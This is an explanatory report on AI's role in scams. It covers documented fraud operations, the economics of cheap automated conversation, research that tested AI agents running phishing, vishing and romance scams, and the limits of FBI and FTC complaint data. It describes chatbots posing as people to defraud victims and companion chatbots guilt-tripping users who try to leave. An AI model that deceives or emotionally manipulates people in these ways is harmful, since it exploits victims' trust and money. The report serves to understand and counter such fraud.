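# Scams and emotional manipulation by AI: documented patterns, vulnerable people and detection

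## How scams work and where AI comes in

A scam is a fraud that deceives victims into willingly handing over money or information. Criminals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write and translate messages, imitate voices and faces, and sometimes keep up the conversation with the victim.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report from the maker of ChatGPT, describes one such operation. A group very likely based in Cambodia bought social media advertisements for an invented dating and escort service, Klub Romantis, and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A man who clicked reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered him a menu of women and relationships and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, automated software handled part of the conversation and human workers using ChatGPT handled the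 rest. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete a series of paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit, each more expensive than the last. Finally, the workers invented one more large fee, which they called the "kill", and blocked him once he had sent all he could. The workers' messages suggest that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could confirm neither figure.

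This report also covers manipulation that involves no criminal. Some companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends, partners or confidants, put emotional pressure on their own users. As in fraud of this kind, a conversation that feels warm or urgent leads a person to act against their own interests.

### Contact, trust-building and extraction

Klub Romantis took its targets through three stages that recur across very different scams: contact, trust-building and extraction (taking their money). Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of scam organisations for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) and call the stages "hook, line and sinker". OpenAI's investigators call them "ping, zing and sting".

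The two sets of names do not quite match. For OpenAI, the middle stage is stirring an emotion, such as attraction, excitement about a deal or alarm about an unpaid bill, and it sometimes happens in the same message as the first contact. For Gressel and colleagues, it is building a relationship over weeks or months. The length of this stage strongly affects where AI is useful. Software can reduce the labour that a long middle stage requires, but a short one depends on a convincing shock, for which an imitated voice or a forged legal notice is more useful than patient chat.

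Romance baiting is the clearest example of a long scam. Scammers build a friendship or romance with someone, then steer them into a fake investment. Many people call this "pig butchering", but Gressel and colleagues avoid the name because it degrades the victims. Workers make contact through "wrong number" texts or dating profiles, and within a few exchanges they try to learn the person's age, job, family situation and investing experience. They drop anyone who has little money, replies rarely or keeps raising doubts. They coax the rest onto encrypted apps, where the original platform can't monitor the conversation.

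The scammer then sends daily messages as a persona with a consistent backstory and some money. One trafficking survivor played a woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, which the operation chose because most men would not ask about the details. The persona gradually introduces investment as a kind of mentoring. At the extraction stage, the victim joins a fraudulent trading platform and sees early gains, which they can often withdraw. This explains much of why careful people lose large sums, since a victim who tests the platform with a small amount gets the money back. After the victim makes bigger deposits, the scammers freeze the account and invent fees.

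### Other common frauds

In an ordinary romance scam, the supposed partner asks for money, perhaps to get through a crisis, whereas a victim of romance-baiting believes the money they send is still their own.

A relative-in-distress call fits all three stages into one conversation because the victim already trusts the relative. In May 2026 a man telephoned Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico while her daughter was at work, according to the news story *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026). Two months later she testified at the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Aging's hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). "It was absolutely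 her voice," she told the senators, according to the news agency story *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026). Voice cloning, which produces speech in a particular person's voice from a short recording, is the likely explanation, but this is an inference from what a terrified parent heard. Neither news account mentions a technical analysis of the sound.

Scammers who impersonate authorities rely on the target's fear or habit of obedience. A caller may claim to be from the police and demand a fine to settle a serious criminal charge, or claim to be from the bank's fraud department and tell the target to move their savings to a "safe" account at once. Scammers also impersonate employers. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong at the British engineering firm Arup paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer and several fake colleagues. The worker had at first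 suspected phishing, which is the use of messages that appear to come from a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link or give up information. According to Arshad, the familiar faces and voices on the call overcame that suspicion.

Task scams offer easy paid work online. The victim completes trivial tasks, sees fictional earnings add up, and is then told to pay money to withdraw them. The Klub Romantis "missions" were a task scam presented as romance.

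A recovery scam targets people who have already been defrauded, promising to get their money back for a fee. OpenAI found one whose operators used ChatGPT to write for at least six fake law firms. They also posed as the FBI's complaint centre and forged bar association cards. They told victims they would charge nothing until they had recovered all the money, then demanded a 15% "service fee" before releasing it. They produced fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from asking anyone else for advice.

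These types are much more useful for describing frauds than for sorting criminals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a single Cambodian network that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation schemes at the same time. The network often combined them, for example by using a dating persona to introduce a gold-trading "opportunity". Counts of losses by scam type therefore depend partly on which part of the scam the victim reports.

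### Models, agents and safeguards

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has learned from a very large body of text and writes replies to what it is given. At first, the model can only continue a piece of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a persona, and whoever builds a product on it adds standing instructions about the role it should play. A shop can create a polite assistant this way, and Klub Romantis created its receptionist the same way.

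A language model has no feelings. As Gressel and colleagues explain, it has learned from fiction, dialogue and supportive exchanges the language patterns that people associate with empathy, and it can refer to earlier details and offer reassurance. But on its own it only responds to messages, does not track the time between them, and can process only a limited stretch of earlier conversation. An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, with memory and tools, and with little human input. Those additions are most of what matters in a long fraud, because someone or something has to remember on Thursday what the victim said on Monday about a sick mother, and write first when the victim goes quiet.

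Developers try to prevent misuse mainly through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and content filters, which are separate programs that flag harmful text going into or out of the model. Both work best when the harm is evident from the text, as with a threat or a request for weapon instructions. But most of a romance-baiting conversation is small talk, such as asking how someone slept. A scammer and a grandson could make identical requests to translate that question into Portuguese, and the harm appears only over weeks, or in a bank transfer outside the conversation.

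A company that runs its model on its own servers can also investigate suspicious accounts and close them. OpenAI did this with the Cambodian network that mixed romance, gambling and police impersonation, after a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp. The developer of an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own machines, can't do this because those users don't need an account.

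### Three roles for AI

AI can be a tool that a human scammer uses, it can hold the conversation with the target itself, or it can be a product whose design or training makes it manipulative. Public discussion tends not to distinguish these cases, although the evidence for them differs greatly in kind and amount.

AI's use as a tool is by far the best documented. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) concluded that most of the scammers the company's investigators had caught were fitting AI into old methods, mainly to translate, write messages and fill social media accounts. One group of scammers generated an entire WhatsApp investment discussion, with an "expert" and several "investors" of varying confidence, and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Anyone who joined the chat found a lively discussion in which the scammers had written every other participant's messages. People inside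 scam compounds, the guarded sites where many trafficked workers run these frauds, described much the same daily use to Gressel and colleagues. Agreement between two sources with such different vantage points is about as good as evidence on organised crime gets. According to *AI Scams Threaten Seniors*, a banking industry witness at the Senate hearing said AI was "industrialising" traditional scams.

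There is less evidence on AI as an agent, and the evidence is changing quickly. In interviews that ran into 2025, insiders described automated first contact to Gressel and colleagues, but none reported an operation that had automated all of the trust-building, let alone the entire scam. The main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than a commercial model. A much more automated case had emerged by September 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a network of fake dating apps. According to *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026), a summary in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, the network had about three bots for each human worker. The bots held most of the conversations, and a person stepped in for a few seconds when a suspicious target asked for a video call or an unusual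 photograph. Anthropic cautions that it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so this one shows that the arrangement exists but not how common it is.

Cost now seems to be less of a barrier to romance scams. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested whether AI agents could run these scams in a synthetic online environment. The safeguards of the most advanced models held, and very small models were not capable enough, but open models of moderate size could do the work for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. Because the study involved no real people, it cannot show what share of real targets would pay.

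An AI product can itself manipulate users without anyone intending a crime. For example, a company may train a companion chatbot on signals that reward long conversations, and the chatbot may end up reproaching users for saying goodbye. Often there is no theft to report, so police files and fraud complaints are of little use for studying this kind of manipulation. Researchers have to examine the chatbots' replies or study their users.

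### Persuasion, manipulation and fraud

Persuasion is the broadest of these terms and covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including by offering honest reasons. Emotional manipulation means influencing someone through feelings such as guilt, fear or affection in ways that bypass their judgement or work against their interests. Fraud is the crime of deceiving someone for gain.

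An emotional appeal is not necessarily manipulative. A charity that shows a true photograph of a flooded village persuades by emotion, but the donor can still check the facts and say no. The kidnapping caller tried to deny Del Mastro that chance by forbidding her to speak and telling her that everything had to happen now. That call combined manipulation and fraud, but each also occurs alone. A forged invoice that an accounts clerk pays without questioning it is fraud with hardly any emotion involved. A chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off is manipulative, though it may state nothing false and take no money. The line between a strong appeal and one that bypasses judgement is hard to draw, and careful readers of the same transcript may disagree about where it falls.

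These distinctions affect how far a finding generalizes. An experiment in which a language model changes people's opinions about tax policy is evidence that it can persuade them, but not that it could get them to empty a savings account.

"Vulnerable" covers both lasting traits, such as cognitive decline, and passing situations, such as a bereavement or a recent loss of money. Recovery scams exploit passing situations. Their targets may have judged risk well a year earlier, but the wish to undo what happened now exposes them. Age is a poor proxy for either kind of vulnerability. Scott (2026), in *Chairman's Opening Remarks*, told the Senate committee that older Americans are often especially vulnerable to fraud, yet a Gallup survey that Arshad cites found no difference by age in how many people fall victim. Both can be true if vulnerability includes how much harm a loss does, since a retired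 person has less time to earn the money back.

### Where the evidence comes from

All evidence on scams is incomplete. Economic models can estimate which people are profitable to target once conversation becomes cheap, but the results depend on how accurate the assumed costs and success rates are. Official complaint figures are based on real losses but miss most of them. Winters (2026), in *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing*, puts the true total at 7 to 25 times what Americans report. Victims also cannot always tell whether AI was involved.

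Investigations by AI companies give the closest view of criminals at work, though each company sees only its own platform and relies heavily on what scammers typed into it. Information about the rest of the operation comes from interviews with people who got out and are safe enough to talk, though what they know may be some months old.

Controlled experiments, unlike complaint records, can show that AI caused a change in trust or behaviour, but ethics rules keep the stakes low. In the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, which 22 people finished, the final request was to install a harmless app. Audits of chatbots, in which researchers often pose as users and score the replies, can become outdated within a week if the company changes the product. Researchers studying vulnerability mostly question people after the fraud, when it is hard to know whether loneliness led to the loss or resulted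 from it.

Automated scam detectors are usually tested on collections with many scams. Scams are rare in real traffic, so whether a detector is usable can depend on its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags.

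## How cheaper conversations change whom fraud can reach

For a scammer, a false positive is someone who replies, takes up hours of conversation and never pays. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) developed an economic model of fraud around these wasted conversations, and recent work on AI-run scams still builds on it.

### Why an unconvincing email can pay

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many emails promising strangers a share of a hidden fortune mention Nigeria, when many readers already associated the country with this fraud. In an online catalogue of such emails, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Scammers who invent the millions and the corrupt officials could just as easily claim to live somewhere else.

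Herley explains that sending the first email costs almost nothing, but a person has to write back to everyone who replies, often many times. A more believable email would bring in more replies, some from people who would eventually pay, but far more from people who would grow suspicious or ask a relative after the scammer had spent hours on them. An absurd opening makes those people delete the email, so the few who answer are the best prospects. Herley guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000, or fewer, would fall for the whole story.

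Herley inferred this from arithmetic, without interviewing scammers or comparing the profits of plausible and implausible emails. Scammers who copied whatever had worked before would send much the same messages. But the model doesn't assume that scammers do the arithmetic themselves, and Herley expects most to find the profitable wording by trial and error.

### The decision rule

A scammer gains on average by pursuing a target if

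*p* × *G* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the target pays, *G* is the amount gained and *c* is the cost of the conversation. (Herley counts the gain after costs and sets it against the loss on people who don't pay, which comes to the same thing.)

Suppose a hypothetical scam brings in $5,000 when it succeeds. If the conversation costs $200 in labour, the target is worth pursuing only if the chance of payment is above 4%. If it costs $5, the threshold falls to 0.1%, so someone with a 1% chance of paying becomes a good prospect. Cheaper conversations also make smaller sums worth pursuing. For a target with that 1% chance, the scam would need to bring in more than $20,000 to justify a $200 conversation, but only more than $500 to justify a $5 one.

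In practice nobody can read *p* off a stranger. Scammers guess it from signs such as job, age or an earlier loss to fraud, and the guesses are often wrong, so pursuing more of the people who would pay also means pursuing more who wouldn't. Herley shows that the most profitable place to stop depends on

((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*C* / *G*)

where *d* is the share of people who would pay, *C* is the cost of an attempt and *G* is now the gain after costs. The larger this number, the pickier the scammer should be. Scarce victims and expensive conversations therefore have the same effect, and a fall in cost can cancel out a shortage of victims.

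In one of Herley's examples, the scammer can rank a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time, and a success brings in nine times the cost of an attempt. If one person in ten would pay, the best strategy pursues about 82% of the payers and 18% of everyone else. If only one in a hundred would pay, it pursues 34% of the payers and 1.3% of everyone else. If payers remain at one in a hundred but conversations become eleven times cheaper, the best strategy returns to 82% and 18%. The scammer then pursues about 2.4 times as many payers, but about fourteen times as many people who won't pay. Most of the extra deception would therefore fall on people who never appear in any record of losses.

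### Who comes within reach

Scammers who use a language model to talk to people have less reason to put doubters off at the start. A believable opening attracts more people who will back out, but that matters little when the scammer doesn't have to talk to them.

Language barriers also cost money to overcome. A gang that wanted victims in Brazil once needed someone who could write Portuguese. Workers in scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that they now use ChatGPT to reach people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Heiding and Lermen (2025) argue in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that fluent translation and long automated conversations transform the economics of fraud, but they give no cost data to support this.

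People also fall for different stories, which has protected them. Herley calculates that splitting the same potential victims into 20 groups, each susceptible to a different scam, cuts the number of victims by a factor of 17, because each scam then wastes more effort on people who won't fall for it. A model that can switch from romance to job offers within one chat would weaken that protection.

Cheap conversation also helps small operators, who can run out of money before they find a victim. In another of Herley's examples, a scammer has $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The chance of going broke before finding a victim is 60%. At $5 per attempt, it would be about 14%.

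### What researchers have priced

Estimates of the cost of writing a tailored phishing email, not counting the rest of the scam, have been tiny for years. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put it at under a cent with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and a few cents with the stronger GPT-4. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts it at $0.002 to $0.004.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates the profit from phishing. Researching a target and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the study's AI tool did both for about four cents. In a test, volunteers clicked on the two kinds of email about equally often. The profit estimate assumes that a successful phish is worth $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to money. If the scammer's labour is valued at an average Russian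 wage, hand-written emails lose about $2 per hour of work and automated ones earn about $95. Building the tool would cost around $16,120 in labour, which the scammer would recover after some 10,000 targets.

The weakest figure is the 2.35%, which the researchers borrowed from legitimate marketing because no credible figure for fraud existed. When they varied it, the break-even point ranged from about 54,000 targets at 0.6% to about 2,900 at 7.9%. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably inflates the profits. The omission is serious because, on their middle figures, about half an hour of human work per click at the Russian wage would use up the entire profit.

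Automated phone calls cost more, mostly because of the synthetic voice. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), a study of voice phishing, estimates that each call costs $0.39 and each success costs between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned the people answering. The researchers suggest that warnings could deter criminals by more than doubling the cost of each success. That seems optimistic because a success would still cost only about a dollar, though the warnings did protect many of the people who received them. The participants were playing secretaries, and the secrets they could give away were fictional.

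Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether an AI agent could carry out the steps of a phone scam, such as logging in to a bank with the victim's password and sending a transfer. It succeeded in 36% of attempts, at an average cost of under $0.75 per success. A successful bank transfer cost $2.51, but only one attempt in five worked, so each theft would cost about $12.50 if failed calls cost as much as successful ones. A researcher played a credulous victim, so these figures apply only to cases where persuasion has already worked.

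The newest estimate, from *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), covers whole conversations. Ten language models played a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee of $70, or $35 up front. Running 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, including the buyer's side, and 737 of them ended in payment, so each payment cost about 2.5 cents to obtain. The buyers were also language models, so the payment rate doesn't show how often people would pay. But at about 1.5 cents per conversation, a scammer who took $35 from one person in roughly 2,300 would cover the cost of the models. At that success rate, $35 payments could hardly cover a human worker's wages.

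A patio furniture scam takes a few messages, however, while a romance scam takes weeks. *Cheap Date?* reports large savings from using AI in romance scams, whereas the insiders thought trafficked labour was still cheaper. Both can be right, since they concern different models and labour prices. A compound that already holds workers captive also saves less by replacing them than a new operation saves by never recruiting any.

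### What stays expensive

All of these estimates price the talking. A scammer still has to reach people, take their money and get it somewhere safe.

Scammers need accounts, advertisements or phone numbers to reach people, and platforms keep closing them. Gressel and colleagues report that scam compounds often pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a dating or social media profile. If a $70 profile lasts for 100 conversations, it adds 70 cents to the cost of each, more than 40 times what a conversation cost in Squire's experiment.

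Large romance-baiting operations still need skilled people to extract the money, and senior staff take over once the target trusts the persona. When early conversation is cheap, these operations can chat with almost anyone and filter later, but they still have to drop most targets before the final stage. For example, if the early conversation costs $5, the final stage takes $300 of a specialist's time, and $5,000 is at stake, the operation should hand over only targets who by then have at least a 6% chance of paying.

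Moving the stolen money may be the tightest limit on scams. It usually passes through mule accounts, whose owners forward money for criminals, knowingly or not. Banks close these accounts once they identify them. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a contest in which AI agents run the scams and other AI agents pose as victims to discover the account details. The scammer starts with 50 mule accounts and loses one each time a decoy succeeds. Scamming becomes unprofitable when decoys make up somewhere between 55% and 60% of the scammer's contacts. Until decoys are very common, the real victims the scammer reaches still pay at about the same rate, so decoys help by making scams less profitable.

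That threshold comes from the simulation and is not a forecast. It also depends on conversation being fairly expensive, since each exchange with a decoy costs the scammer 5 units and a successful theft earns 100. At Squire's prices, ten wasted exchanges would cost well under 1% of the $35 fee. In 2012, when scammers' time was the scarce resource, Herley proposed flooding them with false prospects. Decoys would have to hurt automated scammers mainly by getting their accounts closed.

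Criminals can also pay others to move money, and that trade is growing. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it through nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. The total covers all kinds of crime and does not show what launderers charge. If their fees are falling, this limit is weakening for reasons that have little to do with AI.

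The remaining limit is competition. Cheap conversation gives a scammer less of an advantage when many others have it too and are writing to the same people. Targets who receive several "wrong number" texts a week learn to ignore them, and those who have already lost their savings have little left to take, so both *p* and *G* fall for every scammer. New scammers should keep arriving until the average conversation barely covers its cost. Criminals would then make thin profits, while the public would face many more attempts.

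### What the data could show

If the theory is right, the number of people losing small sums should grow faster than the number losing large ones. Opening messages should become more believable, and fraud should spread into languages that scammers used to neglect. Scammers should also stay longer with targets who express doubts. If moving money is the bottleneck, launderers should be able to charge more.

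Some early figures suggest otherwise. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis found that the average loss to a cryptocurrency scam rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Many more small thefts would have lowered the average. Scammers may be using the labour they save to research the same wealthy targets more thoroughly and court them for longer, which the decision rule also allows. But the average can also rise while small losses become more common, and the cryptocurrency data don't include someone who sends $35 through a payment app for furniture.

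Chainalysis also compared scam operations that had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency to those with no such purchases on record. The AI buyers took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* adds that they received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. If the two groups operated for similar lengths of time, the AI buyers made 4.5 times the revenue from nine times as many transfers, so each transfer was about half the size, which fits the prediction of smaller sums. Chainalysis took the revenue gap as a sign of greater efficiency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. But revenue doesn't account for costs, and big operations buy more of everything, including AI. Researchers would have to follow the same operations from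 before they bought the tools to tell whether efficiency or size explains the gap.

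## What official complaint figures show and miss

Cryptocurrency records show money arriving in criminals' wallets, while victims' complaints also cover bank transfers, gift cards and cash. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. For the first time, it also counted how many complaints mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

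The $20.877 billion includes losses from crimes that are not scams, such as ransomware attacks and thefts of company data. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* puts online fraud alone at 452,868 complaints and $17.7 billion in losses. Total complaints rose by 17% from 2024, and total losses by 26%.

Fake investments account for $8.6 billion of the losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a company's boss or supplier, comes second at $3 billion. Romance scams account for only $929 million, but many victims of romance-baiting presumably report investment fraud instead. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, $7.2 billion of the investment losses involved cryptocurrency, and the FBI attributes much of this to gangs in Southeast Asia.

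### Who reports losing money, and how much

People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 of the FBI's complaints, 37% more than the year before, and reported losing $7.748 billion. Their losses rose 59% from about $4.9 billion, according to PPC Land, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, also puts the increase at about 60%. The average loss per complaint therefore grew by about 16%. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* and Banner Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI scams bilk Americans of billions* (2026) mistakenly state that losses rose 37%, which hides this growth. Both outlets print the same sentence, so the mistake probably came from a shared press release.

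The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, up from about $600 million in 2020, according to Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*. This is far below the FBI's figure partly because only about 46% of the FTC's fraud reports give an age. The FTC has also left FBI complaints out of its age figures because the two agencies use different age brackets. But it includes some of them in its estimates for all ages, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

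Older people report losing money less often than younger adults, but they lose more when it happens. After adjusting for population, people aged 60 and over were 14% less likely than those aged 18 to 59 to report a loss, according to *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026). Their median loss was about $900, and among people aged 80 and over it was $2,000, the highest of any age group.

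The pattern varies by type of fraud. Older adults were more than four times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to fake technical support, and about one and a half times as likely to report losing it to a romance scam. Novak (2026) points out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* that they were less likely to report losses from online shopping fraud. Novak's explanation for the larger sums is that baby boomers hold about half of American wealth.

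But these are rates of reporting, and about 74% of older adults' fraud reports involve no loss of money. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses, more willing to report attempts, or both. If they are more willing to report everything, their true rate of loss is even lower than these figures suggest. But some of the worst losses may never be reported. In 2024, someone else, such as an adult child, filed about 16% of the reports concerning people aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the whole age group. An older person with no relative checking the bank statements may lose just as much without anyone filing a report.

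A small number of victims account for most of the reported losses. Losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older adults' loss reports in 2025 but 70% of the dollars, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026). The 6,769 such reports, up from 1,136 in 2020, averaged roughly $310,000 each. The yearly total therefore depends heavily on whether a few thousand people lose large sums and report them.

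### Why the true total is so uncertain

The FTC estimates that older Americans actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025. *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), the previous year's edition of its report, explains how the agency arrives at such a wide range.

The method starts with a study of nine companies that the FTC had taken to court. The case records named the companies' customers, so an economist could check how many had complained to the FTC or to the organisations that share complaints with it. The share was 2.0% of customers where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% where it was higher. Dividing reported losses by these rates gives an estimate of all losses. For example, $154 million in small reported losses, divided by 2.0%, becomes $7.7 billion.

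The FTC's high estimate applies the 6.7% rate to every loss of $1,000 or more. Its low estimate assumes instead that everyone who lost $10,000 or more filed a report. The calculation below covers people of all ages in 2024.

| Size of loss | Reported | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
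| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion |
| FTC's total | $12.8 billion | $31.3 billion | $195.9 billion |

The two estimates differ only for losses of $10,000 or more, and nobody has measured how often people report those. None of the nine companies had an average loss that large. The total would be about $43 billion if people reported half of these large losses to the FTC, and about $79 billion if they reported a fifth.

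The assumption behind the low estimate is almost certainly wrong. According to PPC Land, 78% of the 3,780 cryptocurrency investment fraud victims the FBI contacted in 2025 did not know they were being scammed, and people who do not know this do not file complaints. The high estimate is weak for a different reason. It assumes that people who lose their life savings are no more likely to complain than people who lose a few thousand dollars, and that people defrauded by strangers abroad complain about as often as customers of companies the FTC could sue.

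For older adults, the FTC also assumes that people who left their age blank were about as old as others who lost similar amounts. Its resulting estimate of older adults' losses in 2024 ranged from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The upper figure rose by 47% the following year. If the FTC kept the same method, that increase comes from multiplying larger reported losses by the same factors and is not new evidence about unreported fraud.

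Other estimates fall within or near the FTC's range. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the annual cost of online scams and crimes at $119 billion or more for businesses and consumers of all ages. This figure resembles the FTC's upper estimate for older people only by coincidence. The federation calls its estimate conservative, but the FTC's low estimate for the same year is about a quarter as large. Winters's Senate testimony put true losses at 7 to 25 times reported losses, while the FTC's estimates for 2024 imply about 2.4 to 15 times.

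Under-reporting could also hide the small thefts that cheap automation makes profitable. If the 2.0% reporting rate holds for these thefts, only about one in fifty people who lost $35 to a fake furniture seller would appear in the FTC's data. A large increase in such thefts would add very little to reported losses.

### What the AI label measures

The FTC's report on older consumers has no data on AI, as Novak notes, so public discussion relies mostly on the FBI's new count. Complaints that mention AI made up 2.2% of all complaints in 2025 and 4.3% of losses. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these complaints and lost $352 million.

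Older people suffered 39% of the losses in complaints mentioning AI, close to their 37% share of all losses in the FBI's data. Complaints mentioning AI account for about 4.5% of older people's losses and 4.1% of everyone else's. That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion about whether criminals use AI particularly against older people.

The share varies more by type of crime. The table compares the AI-labelled losses that PPC Land lists with IC3's totals.

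| Type of crime | Losses with an AI label | All losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Employment | almost $13 million | $363 million | 4% |
| Romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Personal data breach | $19 million | $1.3 billion | 1% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |

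IC3 applies the label only when the person complaining mentions AI, so these shares partly reflect how easy AI is to notice. Someone who invested after watching a celebrity's endorsement may later learn that the video was fake, but an accounts clerk who acted on a fluent email impersonating the chief executive has no way to tell whether a model wrote it. The FBI describes criminals using chatbots to write such emails, yet only 1% of the losses from business email compromise carry the label.

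Relative-in-distress calls, which get heavy news coverage, accounted for just over $5 million of the AI-labelled losses. Such calls may be rarer than the coverage implies or take smaller sums. Many victims may also tell the local police and never contact the FBI. For comparison, people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors of every kind in 2025, according to the FTC (2026).

Counts of complaints labelled as AI-related can miss scams that used AI and include scams that didn't. They miss anyone who spent weeks exchanging affectionate messages without suspecting that a language model wrote or translated them. They can include complaints from people who only guessed that a convincing voice was a clone, or complaints about a fake "AI trading bot" when the scammers only used the phrase to attract investors.

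SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article on the FBI's report, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Whether it is a floor depends on two unknown shares:

losses involving AI = (*a* × $0.9 billion) + (*b* × $20 billion)

Here *a* is the share of the labelled losses in which criminals used AI, and *b* is the same share for the unlabelled losses. If *b* were zero, any mistaken label would make the published figure too high. But even if half of the labelled money had nothing to do with AI, the published figure would be too low if criminals used AI in a little over 2% of the unlabelled losses.

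Scammers very probably used AI in some of the other reported cases too, since Gressel and colleagues and OpenAI found scammers using language models routinely. The $893 million figure for AI-related losses is therefore likely to be an underestimate, although the evidence for this comes from those investigations and not from the complaints. We also can't tell from the complaints how large the underestimate is. If AI was involved in 10% of the other reported losses, it would add $2 billion to the figure, and if it was involved in 50%, it would add $10 billion.

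The FBI draws a stronger conclusion from its figures than they support. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the bureau compares the $632 million in AI-labelled investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall. It says this gap demonstrates that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". The gap only shows that most people did not mention AI, and it would be the same if criminals had used no AI in those cases.

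Even if every complaint involving AI were labelled correctly, the total could include losses that AI played some part in but did not cause. A gang that translates its messages with ChatGPT might have stolen the same money with a hired translator. To estimate what AI added, researchers would need to know how much the gang would have taken without it, which victims cannot tell them.

### Whether the trend points to AI

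Older Americans reported losing about $600 million to fraud in 2020, $1.0 billion a year later and $1.6 billion in 2022. The total then reached $1.9 billion in 2023, $2.4 billion the year after and $3.0 billion in 2025. The fastest growth, 67% in 2021 and 60% in 2022, came almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Losses have since grown by 19% to 26% a year. The yearly increases in dollars have been similar throughout, at $300 million to $600 million.

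Reported losses therefore show no visible jump when chatbots became widely available. AI may still have contributed, since growth might have slowed much more without it. But something else was already driving losses up quickly, and the FTC's data point to possible causes. Between 2020 and 2025, older adults' reported losses grew about twelvefold for scams that began on social media and more than 27-fold for those paid in cryptocurrency, according to Almazora. Social media made it easier for scammers abroad to reach Americans, and cryptocurrency made it easier to collect their money. AI may have helped scammers use both, but the complaints do not separate the effects.

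Easier reporting can also account for part of an increase in recorded losses. The FTC cites research by two economists who found that making its complaint website easier to use brought in substantially more reports. The share of reports from older people grew more than that of any other age group.

From 2020 to 2024, older adults' reports to the FTC of losses under $10,000 rose by 39%, while reports of losses between $10,000 and $100,000 rose by 183% and those above $100,000 by 351%. If AI were increasing fraud by making it easier to converse with victims, small losses should have grown fastest. The low reporting rate for small losses does not by itself explain the difference, since growth would still be visible if that rate stayed steady. The pattern fits better with scammers getting more from each victim. AI could contribute to that, but so could better fake trading platforms and easier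 cryptocurrency payments.

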